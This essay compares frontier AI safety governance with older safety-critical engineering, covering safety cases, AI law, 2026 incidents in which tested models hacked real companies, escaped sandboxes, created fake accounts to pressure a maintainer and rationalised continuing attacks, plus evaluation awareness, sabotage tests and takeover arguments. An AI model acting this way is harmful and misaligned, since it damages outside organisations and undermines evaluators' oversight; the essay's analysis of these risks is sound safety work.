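AI companies, like the Pentagon, decide for themselves when a system is fit to use. The leading companies have at least published rules for the decision, including thresholds that tests can show a model has crossed. They tightened their controls in 2026, after models being tested broke into the computers of real organizations.

### How a company decides

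OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of severe harm that the company tracks, such as cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and the Critical threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

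Before release, staff run evaluations to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A common test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Evaluators switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse, because a refusal does not show what the model could have done. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that many developers' policies address this concern and include conditions for halting development. Other tests examine alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it.

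At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its income, can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

Some checks now come well before public release. OpenAI's Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it, according to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

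Outsiders test models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines some of them before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site. These assessors can learn far more than people who see only the finished product, and the pilot has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and its framework leaves the release decision with its own leaders.

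Developers also publish test results for major models in reports called system cards. Readers can check the reasoning in a system card, but they usually cannot repeat the tests on a version of the model without safeguards.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice explains how to comply. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's plan for complying includes outside evaluators, a yearly assessment of the company's framework, and a report on each covered model, which it reviews at least every six months.

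California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law identifies the models it covers partly by how much computation went into training them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a computation threshold, so it can cover a model that the law misses.

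Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and no EU or American state regulator can block a release beforehand the way Canada's nuclear regulator could keep the Darlington plant from starting. Article 93 of the EU's Act comes closest. It lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but by then people may already be using it.

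Lehane acknowledged in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. California's legislature had already passed SB 813, a bill to designate independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. The bill would give the public better assessments but would not create a regulator with the power to refuse a release. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still recommended that governments build stronger public institutions for testing models before release.

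### A safety case, step by step

Many developers and researchers want a frontier model to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They want one because passing a list of tests does not show why a model is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies use it and suggested that governments consider using it to check compliance with future rules.

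OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It wants structured safety documentation to be required for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

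Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the usual parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence consists of facts that a reviewer can trust, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. Here is an invented case for a model's hacking ability:

| Part | What the developer writes | Doubt that remains |
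|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help. | Customers may give it tools that the developer never considered. |
| Argument | A break-in takes several skills in sequence, and a model that fails on realistic practice networks must lack at least one. | Real networks may have weaknesses that the practice ones lack. |
| Evidence | With good tools and no safeguards, the model broke into none of 50 practice networks. | Better instructions might have produced a success, or the model may have held back. |

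The evidence is also weaker than it looks. After 50 failures in a row, the arithmetic used for reactor software shows only that the success rate is below about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An attacker who succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. So the developer has not shown that the model "cannot" do it. The developer could also argue that filters would stop such requests, but would then need evidence of how often the filters work.

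A safety case is worth writing even when it fails to convince, because a reviewer can see which step to question.

### Why the older method fits AI badly

Two papers from 2026 give nearly opposite explanations for the weakness of AI safety cases. Lee and colleagues think the older method depends on conditions that AI does not meet. Aircraft engineers build to a detailed specification, list the ways parts can fail and test a design that then stays fixed, whereas AI developers train a model on enormous amounts of data toward a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterward what it can do.

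Testers also often lack a reliable list of right answers. Suppose a government office uses a model to evaluate bids for contracts, as in the paper's case study. The office may only be able to compare the model with its human evaluators, whom nobody certified. If it rents the model from another company, the supplier may change it without notice, and the old test results will then be for a model the office no longer uses.

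Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, linked to current measurements so that the safety case changes with the model. Government bodies or accredited companies would check each case, and a registry would store the approved versions. This would help with the office's second problem, because a change of model would show that the evidence was out of date. It would do little for the hacking example, because a template would set out the three doubts but the developer would still have to find better evidence.

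*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defends the older method of making safety cases and argues that AI developers have adopted the name but left out most of the techniques. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. If developers leave out the techniques that worked in nuclear power and aviation, they cannot cite the success of those industries as a reason to trust their own safety cases.

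They propose identifying hazards before training starts and assessing them until the model goes out of service. For example, a developer worried about chemical weapons might change the training data instead of waiting to test the finished model. This approach seems right for the choices developers make. It helps less with abilities that nobody expected, because engineers can't list a hazard they haven't foreseen, and on that point Lee and colleagues have the stronger argument.

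Neither proposal settles how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies of taking this decision away from the public. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year.

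According to Blockport, OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold covers only how bad an outcome has to be, while Starr's limit also covers how often people may die. A safety case needs a limit on frequency before anyone can say that a system is acceptably safe. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, and not all of their suspicions about the companies' motives are easy to verify, but their point about the missing limit does not depend on those motives.

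### From the test to real use

A safety case based on tests also assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. One reason for caution is that a model's behavior varies with the wording of a request, as Lee and colleagues mention. An evaluation that tries each request only once could therefore miss a failure. Users will try many wordings, and a model that refuses a dangerous request 97 times out of 100 will still sometimes help.

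A harder problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Some Claude models from 2025 could distinguish tests from real use when researchers asked them to, including one that mentioned being tested less often unprompted. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass its evaluations and still behave badly in real use.

AISI faced this difficulty when it tested whether two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither attempted sabotage spontaneously, but when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6, an older model. The institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected the test.

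### Attacks on real systems

Conversely, several models have acted on real computers after evaluators had told them they were in a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analyzed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

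In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model's written reasoning included repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's, and attacked it. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it had access to a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the incident, it usually continued the attack. The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus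 4.6.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational errors, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Two experiments changed its assessment of Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points in the original record after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, a fault the company calls biased reasoning.

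If that is right, evaluators cannot treat a model's statement that it is in a test as a reliable account of why it misbehaved.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this serious in its pre-release evaluations. None of them had included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added such exercises, but it expects that other gaps remain and describes designing tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

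It also found a decision during training that had probably made Mythos 5 worse. Engineers had trained two versions. The first practiced on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and on these it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second trained without those tasks and was penalized for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the variation that Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover decisions like this, which a case written only from the final test scores would probably have missed.

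### Whether the newer models are safer

Anthropic then simulated the dangerous situations and tested several models in them. In the hacking scenario, it counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In the escape scenario, it counted attempts to get out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking scenario | Attempts to escape the sandbox |
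|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, but Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, did better than both later models in the hacking scenario. Anthropic advises against using the figures to rank the models precisely. The rates are probably higher than in a fixed test because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary use.

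Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that their surroundings were fake. The simulation cannot show whether they would have stopped on a real system or found an excuse to continue, as Mythos 5 had.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, though it had deliberately given the models internet access. Its report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 evaluation attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

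Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of poor alignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible, but it does not extend to good behavior, which remains weak evidence that a model is safe when the simulation is recognizable.

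Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in these tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, recognized that they were being tested, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a test that models can't distinguish from real use, and such tests will get harder to build as models improve.

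During hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes this escape from the tests at Anthropic and Meta, where models were connected to the internet by accident. Better isolation would have prevented the attacks in those tests regardless of the models' alignment, but OpenAI's models had defeated the isolation itself.

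Monitoring models in use may not catch everything that tests miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Pauses in development

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was also concerned by preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company added safeguards, including the alignment evaluation that Lehane described, and had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

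Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, as it had done before. The August pause is good evidence that a company can interrupt its own work for safety reasons. But OpenAI itself judged when Astra's safeguards were good enough.

An alignment evaluation like Astra's is also hard to interpret. If a model fails it and a later version passes, the passing score alone doesn't show whether engineers fixed the problem or the model became better at recognizing tests.

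A company that waits may also lose customers to one that does not. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui linked this caution to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about models escaping their sandboxes. By December OpenAI was proposing shared rules that would require laboratories to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and what a company would have to do to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

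Delaying a model's release does not remove the danger if the company keeps testing it. Anthropic's internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 both attacked outside organizations, though no customer had access to either.

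## Whether the objections to missile defense software apply to frontier AI

AI companies face the problem Parnas described in 1985, since nobody can recreate the worst case before release. But most AI failures are far from the worst case. A model that invents a legal citation or writes a faulty program does limited harm, and someone can notice the mistake, report it and wait for a better version. A better version would come too late after a catastrophic failure, in which a model might give a terrorist working help with a pandemic virus, or take control of important systems and stop people from regaining it.

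The premises that mattered most in Parnas's case do not hold for ordinary failures. For catastrophic ones, most of them do.

| Parnas's premise about SDI | Ordinary AI failures | Catastrophic AI failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write a specification they trust | Holds, but users can often recognize a wrong answer | Partly holds: the disaster is easy to name, but not the conduct that leads to it |
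| An adversary shapes the inputs | Holds for misuse, but attackers reveal their methods | Holds, and the model itself may be the adversary |
| Nobody can test the system realistically before its first use | Mostly does not hold | Holds |
| There is no time for repairs | Rarely holds | Holds once serious harm has begun |
| Deadlines are rigid and the load is unknown | Rarely holds | Holds mainly for the people trying to stop the harm |
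| The parts keep changing | Holds | Holds |

### Specifications, enemies and deadlines

Nobody can specify exactly what a good answer to every question would be. This matters less for ordinary uses than it did for SDI, because a programmer can run the code a model writes and a lawyer can look up a citation. Developers can name the catastrophic misuses they want to prevent, but they cannot easily write a rule that prevents them. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask for the same laboratory procedure, so the right response depends on facts about the person that the model cannot check.

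Unlike SDI's enemy, people who misuse AI models often reveal their methods before they cause the worst harm, so developers can study the attempts and improve the safeguards. This does not help if the first successful attempt is catastrophic. An AI system might also work against the people testing it, a possibility SDI's programmers never had to consider.

Parnas's point about deadlines applies least to frontier AI, because a chatbot that takes ten seconds longer to answer usually does no harm. Time does matter when a model acts on its own, but the deadline then applies to the people supervising it, because the model may finish a harmful task before they have read what it is doing.

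Changing parts are at least as much of a problem for frontier AI as they were for SDI. Developers often replace their models, and customers connect the models to tools and data that the developers have never seen. Each change makes earlier test results less relevant, but frequent changes also let developers correct mistakes.

### What a billion users can test

Parnas wrote in 1985, about repairs to military software in the field, that "it is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable." A missile shield would have had no opportunity for such repairs, but AI models have ample opportunity because more than a billion people use them. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 book review in the magazine Asterisk.

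The formula used for Darlington's reactor software requires about 4.6 billion requests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. If 700 million people each made one request a week, they would make that many in under seven weeks.

Ordinary use reveals a model's failures only if users recognize them, and many will not notice a subtle error in a medical answer or a piece of code. Their requests also have to include the situation that matters. Billions of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas contain few opportunities, if any, for a model to seize control of a data center. A clean record on those requests is no better as evidence of how the model would act in that situation than years of peacetime operation would have been of how SDI's software would perform in an attack.

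Developers can also release a model in stages, which limits the harm from failures they have not found yet, but this works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If a model fails badly once in 10 million requests, a trial of one million requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. After a full release, the failure might happen many times a day.

Developers can often fix the failures they find. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under a persona called Sydney, tried to break up a New York Times journalist's marriage and responded with jealous rage when it failed. Collier observes that such overt hostility has since become extremely rare in ChatGPT and that current techniques handle the problem reasonably well, but she does not assume they will work on much more capable systems.

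A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace or withdraw it for everyone at once. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what someone has already done with its help.

### Behavior that nobody wrote

Darlington's inspectors could read each routine in the shutdown software and write a table of what it did. Nobody can yet write a complete table of this kind for a frontier model, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training as well as on the code its developers write. So when tests leave a doubt about a model, developers cannot do what Canada's regulator did and settle it by inspection.

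One possible advantage of learned behavior is that some failures are easier to anticipate, though no one can rule out the others. Collier points out that the most capable models learn from text that people wrote, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When these models have acted against people's interests, the reasons have usually been easy to understand. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back, which makes it more profitable.

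Evaluation awareness creates another difficulty that SDI did not have. SDI's engineers worried that a simulation would leave something out, and AI evaluators have the same worry about their tests. But a frontier model may also detect a test from a slightly unrealistic request and change its behavior, whereas SDI's software would have processed a slightly unrealistic missile plume like any other measurement.

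### Parnas on artificial intelligence

Parnas returned to AI in 2017 with *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM. As in 1985, he objected mainly to heuristics, or rules of thumb, which have no theory behind them. People can use them safely because most people will ignore a rule when following it would be stupid, but a computer will follow it anyway. Parnas counted machine learning as heuristic and warned that programs that learn may fail in unusual situations, or because their experience was incomplete or biased.

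Two of Parnas's stories concern adversaries. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a fellow student, built a small box that played a coin-matching game and consistently beat everyone. The box only stored its opponent's past moves and played as if patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. A few years later, Parnas examined a doctoral thesis about a program that seemed to understand drawings and questions about them. He asked to try it and repeatedly made it fail. The thesis supervisor, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, told him that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users."

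In his column, Parnas considered heuristics safe if they only speed up a search and cannot make its result wrong. For example, an AI model can suggest steps in a mathematical proof if a separate program checks every one, because a bad suggestion then wastes only time. Parnas also considered AI harmless when people can accept a wrong answer or none at all, as with a personal assistant on a phone.

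In a talk the next year, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he warned that "programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous." He explained in his column that people come to depend on such programs, may not notice when they fail and may be unable to carry on without them. This seems more relevant to frontier models than to the AI of 2018, because people have less reason to check a better model's work.

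Other parts of his criticism are out of date. He wrote in 2017 that neural networks could perform simple tasks but were generally less efficient than conventional programs. Today's frontier models are neural networks, and they now write conventional programs.

In the column, Parnas also set a very high standard by asking for programs that can be shown to behave correctly in any situation that might arise. No frontier model meets this standard, but the software he knew in 1985 didn't either. He wrote that year that the military software people depended on every day was "not likely to be correct." People managed with it through trial and error, and they can do the same with AI for ordinary failures.

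The abstract of Parnas's 2025 keynote, *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software*, says that AI software "always has been, and always will be, untrustworthy." This goes further than his case against SDI, which was about one system and the circumstances of its use. He expects governments to have great difficulty regulating AI as such, and proposes a set of required properties for all critical computer systems, whether or not they are called AI, which would avoid arguments over what counts as AI.

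He said in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reply to a reader's letter, that he does not share the fear that AI will make people superfluous. He ended his 2018 talk with the advice to "fear sloppiness, not power." Others think the combination of sloppiness and power makes advanced AI so dangerous.

### When the system itself does the harm

A missile shield that failed in its first battle would have let the enemy's missiles kill people, whereas an AI system that fails may do the harm itself.

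A missile shield's failure matters only if someone attacks. Suppose there were a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack in a given decade and a 50 percent chance that the shield would fail if one came. The chance of both would be half a percent. If an AI system turned against its operators, that failure would matter even without a separate disaster.

An unreliable missile defense could also be useful. According to Bowyer, Donald Rumsfeld argued in 2001 that even a defense that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice. That reasoning does not apply to an AI model's safety, because doubt about whether the model is safe does not make it safer.

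A government that doubted its missile shield could install it anyway and keep its nuclear missiles as a backup. But if an AI system were powerful enough to overcome every backup, people would need good evidence that it was safe before they switched it on. The contrast is not complete, because missile defenses can also cause harm. Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew, and a shield might have fired on a harmless rocket.

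### Yudkowsky and Soares's first-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think nobody is close to having that evidence. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking. They argue that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains the part of their case that most resembles Parnas's. It goes roughly as follows:

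1. Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction.
2. The alignment then has to last after the AI has gained that power.
3. The conditions before and after differ in a crucial way, because only the more powerful AI correctly sees that it could take over.
4. If the alignment fails at that point, nobody will survive to try again.

Developers therefore need methods that work the first time, in conditions where they have never been able to test them.

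Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it is powerful to making a coworker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse his power as dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it had a chance to take over, then train it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is dumb enough to be fooled. A smarter AI could notice the difference between being told about a weapon and building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could also try to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how its mind works, and they could not test that theory in the conditions that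 matter either.

Newtonian mechanics shows how a good record can mislead. Its predictions were excellent in many areas, with only small discrepancies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury, but anyone who relied on it to send a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they have strong theories and understand what they are building. They think AI researchers lack both the theories and the understanding.

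This is a serious argument, and its weaker conclusion seems right. Nobody can run a realistic test of an AI that could overpower humanity, just as nobody could run one of a missile shield. But Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that the methods will fail, and the lack of a test isn't enough to support that prediction. Newton's theory failed at high speeds because of a particular fact about the universe, not because every theory fails in new conditions. Parnas's critics made a similar complaint when he went from saying that nobody could know the software worked to saying that nobody would build it.

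### Rehearsals on weaker models

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, accepts much of this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from people, and that developers do have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he thought they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models that fail in the ways they fear, and study whether a model behaves well only to deceive the people training it. He reasoned that their other work will not save them unless they solve deception, but that once they do, they can study the remaining problems in the usual way.

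Christiano also expected AI to improve gradually. Developers keep training their models as the models become more capable, so their methods do not have to work across one huge leap from a weak system to a superintelligent one. He doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because training constantly favors models that do impressive things. Before any AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, people would have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive. Those earlier systems could also speed up alignment research.

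Part of the dispute is about an analogy between evolution and AI development. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people now use contraception, so selecting for one goal can produce minds that pursue others. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a passage quoted in *Max Harms's Shortform*, replied that AI developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to produce minds that keep pursuing the intended goal in new environments. Harms, a novelist who also works on alignment, agreed about the difference but had less faith in the developers' competence.

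Christiano preferred a comparison with animal breeding. He thought that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the whole present range of human behavior. Even with careful breeders, though, he could imagine that friendliness failing in people with abilities far beyond those of current humans. His comparison is therefore more reassuring about AI systems near the human level than about a superintelligence.

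### Whether the rehearsals would be enough

Collier argues that if AI progresses continuously, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance at alignment. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Harms replies that she confuses having only one chance with having learned nothing beforehand. If astronomers discovered a killer asteroid too late for a second attempt at deflecting it, engineers could use everything they knew about spacecraft and would still have only one chance. He considers today's alignment work relevant but insufficient. An AI too weak to take over might also avoid scheming because it would not yet gain anything by it, so the first dangerous AI could be the first to scheme in earnest.

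In the discussion that followed *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier objected that Harms had assumed a misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects a wide range of AI systems that are better than human experts but still cannot defeat humanity alone. Biologists had told her, for example, that an AI could not develop the biotechnology in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenarios without many slow real-world experiments. If she is right, these systems would provide much better rehearsals than today's models, because researchers could study very capable AI while people could still stop it.

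Collier's critics cited the record of earlier safeguards. One reader quoted an example from the book: companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but users later found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. Collier replied that supervision has also worked in many cases. Another reader imagined an honest model monitored by an overseer with no sense of humor. If the model learns sarcasm, the overseer may recognize every word and still miss the change in meaning. A safeguard can therefore fail suddenly even when progress looks gradual.

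Gradual progress can also be fast. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in one year, as he wrote in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At that rate, a company that now has a year to study each generation of models would have 10 to 17 weeks. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration.

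The incidents of 2026 suggest that weaker models provide useful rehearsals. Claude Mythos 5 could not have overpowered humanity, but its attack through a public software repository revealed a fault in its reasoning that Anthropic's tests had missed, and Anthropic then improved the tests. Christiano had this kind of learning in mind. But Anthropic learned about the fault from an attack on real systems and could investigate it because the damage was limited, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with the first failure that leaves nobody able to investigate.

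Their prediction of near-certain extinction still seems too confident. In the same comment, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent and reasonably asked how anyone could be sure that all the work people might do, including work with the help of advanced AI, would be insufficient. But his own figures are hardly reassuring. The low end of his range is ten times the 1-in-1,000 limit that might have satisfied a president about the missile shield's software, although the two numbers measure different things because his is a forecast for AI development as a whole.

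Christiano thought that being able to learn from failures made the scientific problem much easier than Yudkowsky believed, but did not solve the institutional one. Engineers usually fix their mistakes because their products won't work otherwise. A company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so it may have to decide to stop and fix a problem that its customers have not noticed.

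## Whether the engineers' answers would work for frontier AI

A company that stops to fix a dangerous model still has to find out whether the fix worked, and it may have no safe way to reproduce the failure it is worried about. When the engineers in the earlier cases could not fully test a system, they tested its parts separately, proved a small program correct, recorded how long the system ran without failing, simulated conditions they could not reproduce, or made more modest claims about the system. All of these methods help with frontier AI, but they help least with catastrophic failures.

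### Testing the parts

AI companies rarely rely on a single protection. A model may refuse a dangerous request, a filter may block it, and a second model may check the answer. Suppose the filter and the checker each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. If they always miss the same requests, both will miss 1 in 100. Testing each one separately would give the same results in either case, which was also the difficulty with the Eastport panel's battle groups.

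*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions under which many safety techniques could fail at once. In one, a model trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code begins to misbehave in many other areas. If none of a company's techniques can prevent this, using more of them will not help.

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own. They gave 23 models the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random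 inputs.

More than half of the programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115 inputs. The comparison understates the problem, because one very poor program accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 115. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, when the expected number was 5.

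Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one could contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed less than once per million inputs. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of several hundred, compared with a factor of about 40 in the original experiment.

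Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

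Models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although for nearly every question at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

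Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges provides by dividing the number of judges, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges from seven model families, *r* was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors are debatable.

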